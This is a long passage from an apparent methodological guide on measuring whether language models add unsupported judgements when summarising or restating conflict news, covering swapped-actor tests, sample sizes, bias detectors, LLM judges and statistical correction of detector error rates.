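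One program summarized articles by copying sentences from them. The other three wrote their own sentences, and they tended to name Trump less often than another president substituted for him. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump. Most of the programs associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The summaries differed most when the politician was the main subject of the article.

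So a name alone can change a summary. But Zhou and Tan counted names and titles rather than judgements, and they explicitly reject the conclusion that the summaries were anti-Trump. With so many articles, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and they mostly report the direction and significance of the differences, not their size. The four programs are also much older and weaker than current chatbots.

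Other researchers have swapped gender and nationality. Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles by changing first names, pronouns and titles. Gender had little effect on whom the summaries mentioned, but the details that the models invented showed evidence of bias. One summary called a woman the "first female executive" of her company, which the article did not support. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, reuses these articles with one male–female pair for each and asks for one-sentence summaries. In *AdvSumm* (2025), which swapped nationalities, the rate of invented details varied with the countries involved. These results are a reason to expect bias in what a model adds, even when it selects facts even-handedly.

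A test that changes the actor in a report should also include neutral edits for comparison, because harmless edits can change a model's output too. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had models classify reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, for instance as battles or as attacks on civilians. They then changed the actor in some reports, for example from "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group". For the Cameroon reports, this changed 11% of the labels given by Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Neutral edits changed 27% (confidence interval 8% to 55%), and without that comparison the 11% could easily have been mistaken for bias.

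Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, found something similar with 5,600 pairs of prompts about imaginary violations of international law. In one pair, the first prompt describes Russia bombing an apartment building and killing Ukrainian civilians, and the second swaps the two countries. Seven models gave legal analyses, and an LLM judge scored from 0 to 15 how differently each model treated the two versions. The average was 3.78 in a sample of pairs about countries in conflict or tension. Rewording the first line of the prompt without swapping the countries produced an average of 2.54, so about two-thirds of the apparent unfairness was ordinary variation between answers.

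### When the swapped report is untrue

Real countries have different histories, so a model may detect that a report no longer fits the facts after the countries are swapped. Zhou and Tan's replacements turned some 2020 articles about President Trump into articles about President Biden, who had not yet taken office. Some uses of "Vice President" in the summaries may have been clumsy corrections of this error.

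In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events with two opposing national viewpoints, and asked which viewpoint was correct. For events involving the United States and China, Llama 4 Maverick rejected both viewpoints 26% of the time when they had the right country labels and 76% of the time when the labels were swapped. The increase looks more like the model detecting the wrong labels than favouring a country.

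In the study by Abboud and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the facts of only one version in 22% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension. The researchers set their scenarios in 2028, in places with generic names such as "Eastville", to avoid clashes with real events. Moving the date to 2023 made two of the seven models clearly more uneven. The equivalent in a summarising test would be a summary that adds a doubt about one version of the report but not the other. The coder should record such doubts separately from added blame.

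A more basic objection to swaps is that equal treatment is the wrong standard for states because they behave differently, as Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) argue in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. They instead compare models' descriptions of countries with those countries' voting records in the UN Security Council. This makes sense when someone asks a model which country is less cooperative, but it is much less convincing for a summary, because the source already states what each party did. Russia's record in 2022, for example, doesn't justify adding an adjective to a summary of a report about something else.

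Invented countries avoid the problem because no history contradicts either version. But they can't show how a model applies what it has learned about real countries, which is the thing most worth testing. A model might treat the invented Arvia and Belmora identically and still be harsher on Pakistan than on India. Invented names can also affect the results. Of the answers that favoured one of the fictional countries Aurelia and Ferrum, 76% favoured Aurelia. Abboud and colleagues suggest that the names' connotations may be responsible.

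It is therefore best to run the same report with a pair of real names and a pair of invented ones, and to swap the names within each pair. The invented pair shows how much the outputs differ when the names have no history behind them. Estimating how often leakage happens in ordinary use still requires real, unaltered reports.

### Choosing a task and wording the prompt

A tester could use any kind of restatement, but the rates of added judgement won't be directly comparable between kinds, because a 300-word answer has far more room for a judgement than a ten-word headline. The last column of this table gives expectations based on how the tasks work, not measured results.

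| Task | What to hold constant | Where to expect added judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Length | Closing verdicts, and quotations that lose their speaker |
| Paraphrase | The instruction to keep every fact | Single verbs and adjectives |
| Headline | Number of words | The main verb, and accusations stated as fact to save space |
| Translation | The two languages and the direction | Words with no exact equivalent, which only bilingual coders can judge |
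| Sourced answer | The question and the available pages | Words taken from the question or from another page |

It is best to begin with summaries and paraphrases of the same source texts. A paraphrase leaves little out, so comparing it with a summary helps separate the words the model adds from the effects of shortening.

The instruction should be plain, such as "Summarise this report in about 80 words." *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a research competition, used two more elaborate prompts. It instructed the model to use a neutral tone in one and to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article" in the other. Neither would suit the main test, because the first could hide leakage and encourage neutralisation, and the second directs the model to look for bias.

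Sourced answers need more care because a question can imply a stance. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared questions made by inserting a fixed phrase into templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" with questions that a language model wrote, guided by examples from real users. Three LLM judges scored the answers from −2 to +2. On the Russia–Ukraine war, where positive scores favoured Ukraine, GPT 5.4 mini averaged 0.79 on supposedly neutral template questions that asked for information, but only 0.06 on the neutral questions that the language model had written. The templates contained the phrase "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which Chalkidis thinks the model treated as implying that the invasion was unjustified.

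Across all six topics and three types of request, answers to neutral template questions were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for answers to the other questions. But climate change and Russia–Ukraine accounted for 85% of the divergence, and questions asking for information or opinions about Israel–Palestine accounted for almost none. It's debatable which set of questions was distorted, since "invasion" accurately describes what Russia did, and questions written to sound even-handed may encourage even-handed answers. The study didn't measure stance leakage, because none of the answers restated a given source, but it does show that two testers could reach different conclusions about the same model because they worded their questions differently.

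A tester should have the annotators check the questions as well as the sources. For a border clash, "What happened at the border on Monday?" is better than "Why did India attack?" Versions in each side's vocabulary are worth including as separate conditions, because real users ask loaded questions.

### The source alone or live search

When the prompt contains the whole source and the model can't search, any judgement in the restatement that is in neither the source nor the instruction came from the model. This is the right setting for swapped-actor pairs and for any claim about what the model itself does.

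Live search is closer to what many readers use, but an added word may come from another page, as Perplexity's "aggressive" may have done. The tester should save every page the assistant retrieved, record the date, and look for the word in those pages. Swapped pairs don't work with live search, because the search would turn up the real events.

Results from testing a model on its own may not carry over to the chatbot built on it. Chalkidis tested models without web access and expects chatbots to respond differently, partly because they can search the web and partly because companies add safety filters and personalisation.

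### How many articles and outputs

Suppose one model adds judgement in 3% of its summaries and another in 6%. A test of whether they differ usually follows two conventions. A 5% significance level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means having four chances in five of detecting a difference that exists. The number of outputs needed from each model is then:

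n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the two conventions. With rates of 0.03 and 0.06, this comes to 7.84 × 0.0855 ÷ 0.0009, or about 750.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten summaries of the same article aren't, because whatever leads a model to add a judgement once will probably do so again. The intra-article correlation, r, measures this dependence. It is 0 if summaries of one article are no more alike than summaries of different articles, and 1 if they all get the same result. The equivalent number of independent outputs is the total number divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of outputs per article. With ten outputs per article and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7.

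| Articles | Outputs per article | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10 | 750 | About 200 |
| 75 | 100 | 7,500 | About 245 |
| 375 | 2 | 750 | About 575 |
| 750 | 1 | 750 | 750 |

A test with the equivalent of 200 independent outputs per model would detect the difference between 3% and 6% only about three times in ten. Generating more summaries of the same 75 articles hardly helps, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 75 ÷ 0.3, or 250, independent outputs. The money is better spent on certifying more articles.

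The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a small pilot should replace it with an estimate. At 0.1, the 750 outputs from 75 articles would be about as informative as 395 independent outputs. The calculation is also likely to be pessimistic when both models summarise the same articles, or when the test compares the two halves of swapped pairs, because differences between articles then partly cancel out. In those cases, the analysis should compare results within each article.

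The same dependence affects the margin of error. Abboud and colleagues built their pairs from 61 scenario templates, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole templates instead of individual pairs. For Qwen3.5-122B, the gap between countries in conflict or tension and the control countries was 2.11 points, with an interval from 1.53 to 2.68. When they resampled pairs of countries instead, the interval widened to between 1.14 and 3.08. Countries can matter as much as articles, so a test built on 300 reports of a single war can't establish how a model treats other wars.

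## Detecting added judgement in a text

A test that compares two models on 750 summaries each produces 1,500 texts to code, more than most teams can do by hand. Software can do some of this coding, but most of the available methods are designed to find biased language in a single text, whereas stance leakage is a difference between two texts.

An invented pair shows why this matters. The source reads:

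"Arvia fired rockets at a Belmoran border post on Monday, killing four soldiers. Belmora's defence minister called it an act of terrorism. On Tuesday Belmora bombed an Arvian airfield, killing two mechanics. Arvia's president called the bombing barbaric."

A model summarises it as follows:

"An Arvian act of terrorism killed four soldiers on Monday. On Tuesday Belmora punished Arvia with a measured strike on an airfield, killing two mechanics. Arvia's president called the bombing barbaric."

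The summary adds three judgements, all in Belmora's favour. "Act of terrorism" was the minister's phrase, but the summary uses it without attribution. "Punished" implies that Arvia had done wrong, and "measured" praises Belmora. "Barbaric" is probably the harshest word in the summary, but it isn't leakage because both texts attribute it to Arvia's president. A good detector would flag the three added judgements but not "barbaric". The results below for this example are predictions based on each method's design, not output from real runs.

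Many of the accuracy figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that the method flagged correctly, and recall (R) is the share of items it should have flagged that it did. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R). It is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either P or R is low.

### Word lists

The oldest methods check each word of a text against a list. In 2013, Marta Recasens and two colleagues studied edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had made to remove bias from articles. Their program relied on lists of words that often introduce bias, such as verbs that presuppose that a statement is true ("revealed"), verbs that cast doubt on it ("claimed") and subjective adjectives. When given a sentence that an editor had corrected, the program identified the biased word on its first guess about 34% of the time. People recruited online did so about 37% of the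 time. Every sentence in the test contained a biased word, so these figures don't show how often the program would wrongly flag a neutral sentence.

Other lists score each word for valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much control it suggests). Saif Mohammad's 2018 lexicon scores about 20,000 English words this way. A tester can compare the average word scores of the source and the summary.

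Word lists work badly for war reports because "killed" and "bombed" are unpleasant words even when a reporter uses them neutrally. In the example, a list would probably pick out "terrorism", "barbaric", "killing" and perhaps "punished". It would miss "measured", which is a calm word. The source also contains "terrorism" and "barbaric", so its average score would be close to the summary's, even though the summary is much more partisan.

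Word lists are an older method of detecting added judgement, but they are free and anyone can inspect them. A short list of verbs such as "admitted" and "claimed" is still an easy way to find sentences that a person should read.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. In 2020, Reid Pryzant and colleagues collected about 180,000 Wikipedia sentences, each paired with a version that an editor had made more neutral. They trained a system to find the biased words and rewrite them. Its best version exactly matched the editor's correction in about 46% of the test sentences. This figure understates the system's ability, because a sentence often has more than one good correction. It also measures rewriting as well as detection.

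Much of the later work uses BABE, a set of about 3,700 news sentences that trained annotators labelled as biased or not. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) tests two bias classifiers on it and compares how they reach their decisions. BABE's annotators agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a classifier that matched their labels very closely would partly be reproducing their particular habits.

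*HierBias* (2026) shows the progress on BABE. A simple classifier based on word frequencies has an F1 of 0.62, and BERT, a language model from 2018, reaches 0.74. The program bias-detector, which *To Bias or Not to Bias* (2025) introduced, reaches 0.83. HierBias itself, which also uses the surrounding sentences, reaches 0.85. On BASIL, a second set of news sentences that HierBias had not trained on, its F1 falls to about 0.76 and bias-detector's falls to 0.74. Moving to unfamiliar news therefore lowers the F1 of both programs by about 0.09, several times the 0.02 difference between them.

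Even the figures for a single program vary. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) reports that bias-detector has a precision of 92% on BABE, while *HierBias* reports 83%. About one in 13 flagged sentences is a false alarm at the higher figure, compared with one in six at the lower. The two evaluations may have used different parts of the dataset.

*LLM BiasScope* also tested a toxic-comment detector, which found every biased sentence but had a precision of only 56%. Its F1 was still 0.72. Flagging every sentence would earn the same score on a set in which 56% of the sentences are biased, so a detector can score slightly above 0.7 with little ability to tell biased sentences from neutral ones.

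Fine-tuned classifiers like HierBias are the strongest in these comparisons at labelling single sentences. On the invented summary, such a classifier would probably flag the sentence about terrorism. It might well flag the faithful quotation too, because "barbaric" is a loaded word, and it might or might not flag "measured". A label of "biased" also doesn't identify the party concerned or the person speaking, which the tester needs to know later.

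Some classifiers look for framing instead of loaded words. The Media Frames Corpus (2015), a collection of news articles, has labels for 15 general angles, such as economics, morality, and security and defence. *Beyond the Battlefield* used a small language model, Mistral-7B, to assign these labels and tested it on 32,000 articles from the corpus, where its precision averaged 0.39 and its recall 0.58 across the labels. Better accuracy would not help much in detecting added judgement, because a summary can add blame without changing the subject. Both texts in the example are mainly about security.

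### Methods that identify the target

Connotation frames record what a verb implies about its subject and its object. If a writer says that one country "violated" another, the verb suggests that the writer sides with the victim. Hannah Rashkin, Sameer Singh and Yejin Choi introduced these frames in 2016, with crowdsourced ratings for roughly 1,000 common verbs. They also trained a model to predict such implications for unrated verbs, and it was right roughly two-thirds of the time.

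Of the older methods, this one is best suited to detecting the judgement in "punished". An entry for the verb can record that the object suffers and that the writer may think the object deserved to. But one entry covers every use of a verb, and a storm that "punished" a coastline implies no guilt. The method also doesn't cover "act of terrorism" or "measured", because they aren't verbs.

Target sentiment classifiers label a sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards a given party. Felix Hamborg and Karsten Donnay presented one, NewsSentiment, in 2021, and trained it on more than 11,000 labelled sentences from political news. Its F1 score was about 0.83, and almost as high on sentences with several targets.

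Descriptions of bad events lower the score, as does negative wording. "Belmora bombed an Arvian airfield, killing two mechanics" may well score as negative towards Belmora, although it contains no judgement. In the invented summary, "punished" and "killing" could easily outweigh "measured", so a sentence favourable to Belmora would be scored as hostile to it.

Target sentiment is more useful for swapped-actor pairs, because the events affect both versions' scores equally. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi use a related measure, sentiment towards named entities, on FairNews.

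### Why faithfulness checks miss added judgement

Many teams already run automatic checks on whether their summaries are faithful, but these checks can miss added judgement. One common check uses an entailment model, which estimates whether a sentence must be true if the source is true. The sentence about Belmora's strike could easily score well despite "punished" and "measured", because the day, the target and the number of deaths are correct. If it does score badly, the team can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was a wrong date or an added adjective.

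The other common check is an LLM judge with a written rubric. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) used a rubric under which a sentence is faithful only if the source supports every factual claim in it. The rubric also states that "Stylistic paraphrasing is acceptable; only factual content matters." A judge applying this could reasonably treat "measured" as style. It could also pass "act of terrorism", since those words are in the source. But the judge must also fail a sentence that introduces new information or leaves any doubt, so another judge might reject both. The rubric has no criterion for praise or blame.

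The instruction makes sense for finding factual errors, because a judge that flagged every paraphrase would be useless. But it also lets a model pass a faithfulness test while adding judgements to its summaries. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) similarly classes "sensationalist" and "euphemistic" summaries as matters of style, along with academic and poetic ones. It puts summaries that hint at hidden agendas or contradict the article in a separate category.

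Some rubrics do count added judgement. The error categories in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) include opinions and biases that a summary has added. A tester who wants to reuse a faithfulness score should first check whether its rubric has such a category. Even if it does, the tester would need the separate count for that category, because the total mixes added opinions with other errors.

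Human labels can miss a single added word of judgement, such as "measured", in an otherwise accurate summary. Most faithfulness datasets contain one verdict per summary, which is supposed to be "unfaithful" if any sentence is unsupported. Zhang and colleagues found that people's verdicts often more closely reflect an average of the sentences. In one dataset of 20,000 summaries, all five of their LLM judges objected to at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries labelled faithful. A manual check of 27 of those sentences confirmed that 24 were unfaithful.

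Checking sentence by sentence is better but not sufficient. When the researchers broke sentences into smaller claims, they found errors inside sentences that people had approved. For example, one summary called a disorder "rare" without support from the source. An added judgement is often just as small, so each expression should be checked individually.

Some cases will remain unclear however small the unit of text being checked. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), three annotators checked claims from summaries of short stories, and all three agreed on only 73% of the claims written by language models. The figure was 76% for claims written by people, so the models didn't cause the disagreement. Stories leave more to interpretation than news reports do, but news reports can be ambiguous too. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) has a category for summaries that are hard to judge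 as faithful or unfaithful, including some that give a cause the source doesn't state. "Retaliated" often implies such a cause, so a detector should be able to answer "unclear" instead of having to guess.

### Extracting each judgement and looking for it in the source

Running a single-text method on both the source and the summary and subtracting one score from the other does not fix the method. It can find added judgement where there is none, because summaries are shorter. If a 20-sentence report contains one loaded quotation and a faithful three-sentence summary keeps it, the share of loaded sentences rises from 5% to 33%. Subtraction can just as easily miss judgement that was added. "Act of terrorism" appears in both texts of the example, so it cancels out, even though the source reports it as one side's accusation and the summary states it as fact.

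The detector therefore has to match individual judgements, including who makes them. A language model can do this because it can take both texts at once and answer questions about them. The work divides into two steps:

1. Extract. Give the LLM judge the output without the source. Ask it to list every expression that praises, blames or excuses a party, and to copy the exact words. For each one it should also record the party concerned, whether the expression is for or against that party, and who is speaking.
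2. Look up. Give the judge the source and the list. For each item, ask whether the source makes the same judgement of the same party, and who makes it there. The judge should copy the matching words or answer "none".

A fixed rule then compares the two records. For the invented summary, a correct run would produce this table:

| Words in the output | Party and direction | Speaker in the output | Speaker in the source | Result |
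|---|---|---|---|---|
| "act of terrorism" | Against Arvia | The summary itself | Belmora's defence minister | Leakage: lost attribution |
| "punished" | Against Arvia | The summary itself | None | Leakage: new judgement |
| "measured" | For Belmora | The summary itself | None | Leakage: new judgement |
| "barbaric" | Against Belmora | Arvia's president | Arvia's president | No leakage |

Parts of this procedure have already worked elsewhere. *Beyond the Battlefield*, an analysis of Israel–Palestine coverage, used a model to process about 9,000 articles and return an excerpt, its target and a reason for each loaded passage it found. The researchers read through outputs and found them faithful to the articles, but this check doesn't show how many loaded passages the model missed.

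*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* supports using separate prompts for broad and specific classifications. The task was to decide whether an article cast a person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent, and then to choose a more specific role, such as "deceiver". A single prompt got both levels right for at most 35% of the development examples. Using a separate prompt to choose the broad role first raised the best result to 44%. Asking the model to justify its answers did not improve accuracy overall, but it is still useful to have the model quote the exact words that support each answer. A tester can then search the document for those words and discard any item whose words don't appear.

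The same study gives a reason not to shorten long sources before giving them to the judge. The model identified the broad role correctly 93% of the time when given the full article, but only 69% of the time when given a neutral summary of it. A judge given only a neutral summary would miss some of the source's own judgements and count faithful restatements of them as additions.

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) offers a way to separate a text's own voice from the views it reports. Two LLM judges labelled each sentence of an answer as fact or reported opinion, as the speaker's own stance, or as filler. Sentences on which they disagreed counted as filler. The method needs two changes to detect stance leakage. The judges labelled a mixed sentence by its main function, so a factual sentence containing the evaluative word "measured" would count as fact. Treating disagreements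 as filler would also remove borderline words like "retaliated", which people most need to see, from the results.

The procedure fails mainly when the extraction step misses an expression, because nobody then looks it up in the source. A tester can estimate how often this happens by inserting known judgements into faithful summaries and counting how many the judge finds, though planted judgements are likely to be more obvious than natural ones. The look-up step can also accept too loose a match, such as treating "heavy-handed" in the source as support for "brutal". Framing changes that add no words need a separate check.

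### How well language models judge conflict news

None of the accuracy figures so far measures this two-step task. The closest evidence, from studies in which language models labelled single texts about wars, is mixed.

Banik and colleagues gave GPT-5 headlines and posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict and asked it to choose among seven labels, such as "biased against Israel" and "unbiased". It chose the same label as the human annotators for 55% of the texts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.34. The three human annotators, labelling independently, reached 0.65 to 0.68 among themselves. When a text was subtle, GPT-5 tended to label it "unbiased", which in a leakage test would make the tested model look more neutral than it is.

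A much smaller model, RoBERTa, did better after training on the three annotators' labels, with 77% accuracy on texts it had not seen. Part of that advantage comes from learning how those annotators labelled. The model also learned some crude associations. For example, it classed "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, although the sentence mentions no Palestinians.

Longer instructions didn't reliably help either. In further tests on samples of 656 to 877 texts, GPT-5's accuracy was 68% with a bare request, 63% with the label definitions and 58% with examples added. The drop is weak evidence that longer instructions reduce accuracy, because most of these texts were unbiased or unclear, the samples differed in size, and kappa was below 0.1 throughout. It is still a good reason to test a prompt against human coding before relying on it. A newer model may do better on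 the same texts, and whether a source contains a given judgement is a narrower question than whether a headline is biased, but the tester has to measure how much either helps.

A version of RoBERTa that had not been trained on the labels missed over half of the texts that people had marked as biased against Palestine, but only 42% of those marked as biased against Israel. Suppose a summarising model added 100 judgements against each side. A detector with these miss rates would find 58 of the judgements against Israel but fewer than 50 of those against Palestine, so this even-handed model would appear to lean against Israel. Testers should therefore calculate a detector's accuracy separately for each party.

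*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* describes a system that assigns roles to entities in articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine. The system identified the broad role correctly in 89% of the test cases, but it got both the broad and the specific role right in only 35%. It also had to choose one of three broad roles for every entity, so it could not answer that the article passed no judgement, which is the answer a leakage detector should give most often.

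Different models can also label the same coverage very differently. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models label BBC and Guardian articles on the two wars as left, centre or right. The table gives the percentages labelled left and right after each war began. The rest were labelled centre.

| Coverage | BERT classifier | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
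|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, Israel–Hamas | 12 left, 46 right | 49 left, 17 right | 12 left, 5 right |
| Guardian, Israel–Hamas | 33 left, 46 right | 69 left, 11 right | 33 left, 5 right |
| BBC, Russia–Ukraine | 16 left, 42 right | 33 left, 13 right | 6 left, 5 right |
| Guardian, Russia–Ukraine | 32 left, 44 right | 49 left, 8 right | 10 left, 3 right |

The BERT classifier most often labelled the BBC's reporting on the Israel–Hamas war "right", while DeepSeek most often labelled it "left" and Gemini "centre". The study had no human labels, so it can't show which model came closest to a reader's view. The researchers also chose not to define "left" and "right" for DeepSeek and Gemini, which probably increased the disagreement. An article can also be left-wing without favouring either side in a war. Newer versions of the models may behave differently.

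The three judges did agree that the Guardian was further to the left than the BBC on both wars. This suggests that a single judge's comparisons are more trustworthy than its absolute labels, but the study also contains a counterexample. After the Israel–Hamas war began, the BBC's coverage moved to the right according to the BERT classifier and to the left according to DeepSeek.

The grammar of a sentence can also affect a model's answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four small models how strongly they agreed with policy statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Rewriting a statement without changing its meaning, for example from active to passive, typically moved the answer by half a point to just over one point. The models were giving opinions on policy, so the effect may differ in size when models assess news.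 Still, this result is a reason to ask a judge model for the exact words of a judgement instead of a score out of seven.

### When the judge shares the model's slant

A judge model may miss a slanted word because it would have used the same word. Suppose the model under test adds praise for Belmora to 20 summaries and praise for Arvia to five. If the judge classifies half of the praise for Belmora as plain description but flags all of the praise for Arvia, it will report ten cases of praise for Belmora and five for Arvia. The measured difference is then five cases instead of 15. If the judge missed 15 of the 20 Belmora cases, the measured difference would be zero.

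The risk of bias is greatest when a model assesses its own work. Min and colleagues found that language models were systematically biased when evaluating their own summaries. Liu and Ren warn that judges can favour text from their own family of models, so they took their two judges from different families. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, used a jury of three models and checked it against 320 expert labels.

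Agreement between judges from different model families is helpful but doesn't prove that they are right. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same press coverage. If that coverage routinely calls one side's fighters terrorists, all the judges may treat the word as neutral.

A more direct precaution is to hide the parties' identities. Before the judge receives the source and the output, a program replaces the countries' names in both with "Country A" and "Country B", and also replaces the names of their leaders, cities and armies. The judge can still see that "measured" is praise without knowing which country it favours. If the event is famous, the remaining details may identify the countries.

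The name-swapping check for human coders also works for a judge if the tester swaps the names in both the source and the summary. The check can miss a word that a judge accepts for either side, such as "terrorist". People with opposing sympathies should therefore code a random sample of the outputs, including some on which all the judges agreed.

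## Turning detector output into an error-corrected rate

Every detector makes mistakes, and when added judgement is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. The share of summaries the detector flags may then be far from the share that add a judgement. If people have coded some of the same summaries, a tester can estimate how often the detector is wrong and correct the rate.

### Why raw counts mislead

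Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of outputs with added judgement that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of outputs without added judgement that the detector leaves unflagged. Suppose 40 of 1,000 summaries contain added judgement, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added judgement | 32 | 8 | 40 |
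| No added judgement | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 8% of the summaries, twice the true rate, and 48 of its 80 flags are false alarms. It wrongly flags only one clean summary in 20, but there are 24 clean summaries for every one with added judgement.

Raw counts can also be too low, because the detector misses some cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that false alarms and missed cases cancel out at one true rate, which is 20% for this detector. On average, the raw count is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. Raw counts also understate the differences between models. If a second model added judgement to 8% of its summaries, twice the first model's rate, the detector would flag about 11% of them, and the second model would look less than 40% worse.

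### Accuracy and kappa

The detector in the example classifies 944 of the 1,000 summaries correctly (94.4%), while a program that never flagged anything would classify 960 correctly (96%).

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the detector and the human coders would agree if each flagged summaries at random but kept the same flagging rate. The coders flag 4% of the summaries and the detector flags 8%. By chance, they would both flag 0.3% and both pass 88.3%, so the expected agreement is 88.6% and kappa is about 0.51. The program that flags nothing has a kappa of 0.

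But kappa also depends on how common leakage is. If 500 of the 1,000 summaries contained added judgement, the same detector's accuracy would fall to 87.5% and its kappa rise to 0.75. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this paradox, in which two raters agree about nearly everything but get a low kappa because one outcome is much more common. A kappa from a test set in which half the summaries leak therefore can't be compared with one from ordinary summaries. Testers should also publish sensitivity and specificity, which the correction requires.

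### The correction

Let t be the true rate, p the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged outputs are the real cases that the detector catches plus its false alarms:

p = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives p = t × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore:

t = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%, which matches the true rate.

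Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. However, its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate, mainly because the test's specificity came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people.

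A leakage test can easily have the same problem. If the tester estimates the detector's errors from 100 summaries with added judgement and 100 without, the 95% interval around the corrected 4% runs from zero to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. For a fixed amount of human coding, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a calibration set with nearly six summaries without added judgement for each one with it.

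Coding a random 1,000 summaries would narrow the interval to between about 1% and 7%. But the human labels alone would give an interval of roughly 3% to 5%. Lee and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches implies that this detector would need a specificity of about 0.98 before correcting its output beat counting the human labels. When leakage is rare, a tester who can code a large random sample should therefore use the human count as the main estimate. The detector can still refine that estimate through prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the human rate if the detector flags a different share of the full set than of the human-coded sample. In this example, that would narrow the interval by at most about a sixth.

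If several outputs come from the same article, the tester should again resample whole articles to calculate the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole scientific papers, and also varies the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds before recalculating the corrected rate.

The formula can give an impossible answer, such as a corrected rate of −2.7% when the detector flags only 3% of a model's summaries. This can happen by chance, because a detector with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of clean summaries on average but may flag fewer in any one sample. It can also happen because the specificity was measured on a different kind of text. The tester should report zero with its interval and check whether the calibration text resembles the summaries.

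### Sharing one calibration between models

A detector can be more accurate on one model's writing than on another's. *Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024) found that GPT-4 often mistook emotional language for framing. For example, it classed a headline about the growing list of people killed in mass shootings as framed because the subject evoked sadness. A detector that makes this mistake would raise more false alarms about a model that writes vividly.

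Suppose a plain model and a vivid model both add judgement to 4% of their summaries, but the detector's specificity is 0.95 for the plain model and 0.92 for the vivid one. The detector flags 8% of the plain model's summaries and 10.9% of the vivid model's. If the tester corrects both figures with the plain model's specificity, the rates become 4% and 7.8%. The vivid model then appears to add judgement almost twice as often, a wider gap than before the correction.

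Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a more extreme case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An LLM judge, Mistral Large, marked the answers, and Fiedler corrected its marks using the same error rates for both models. After the correction, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen 2.5, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, and the shared correction magnified the difference.

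Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A version of prediction-powered inference got the direction right but estimated the lead at about 15 points, three times its true size. No formula fully corrected for the judge's poor accuracy. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ widely between models.

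A tester can also ask how large an error would reverse the result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this for three differences between rates, of 2.3, 7.0 and 16.7 percentage points. If each rate could be wrong by five points, the difference between two rates could be off by ten, so only the 16.7-point difference would be sure to keep its direction.

### Frame In, Frame Out

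Pastorino and Moosavi used a different correction in *Frame In, Frame Out*, a study of framing in machine-written news summaries. They took 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems, from two existing collections. The articles came from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary written by a person.

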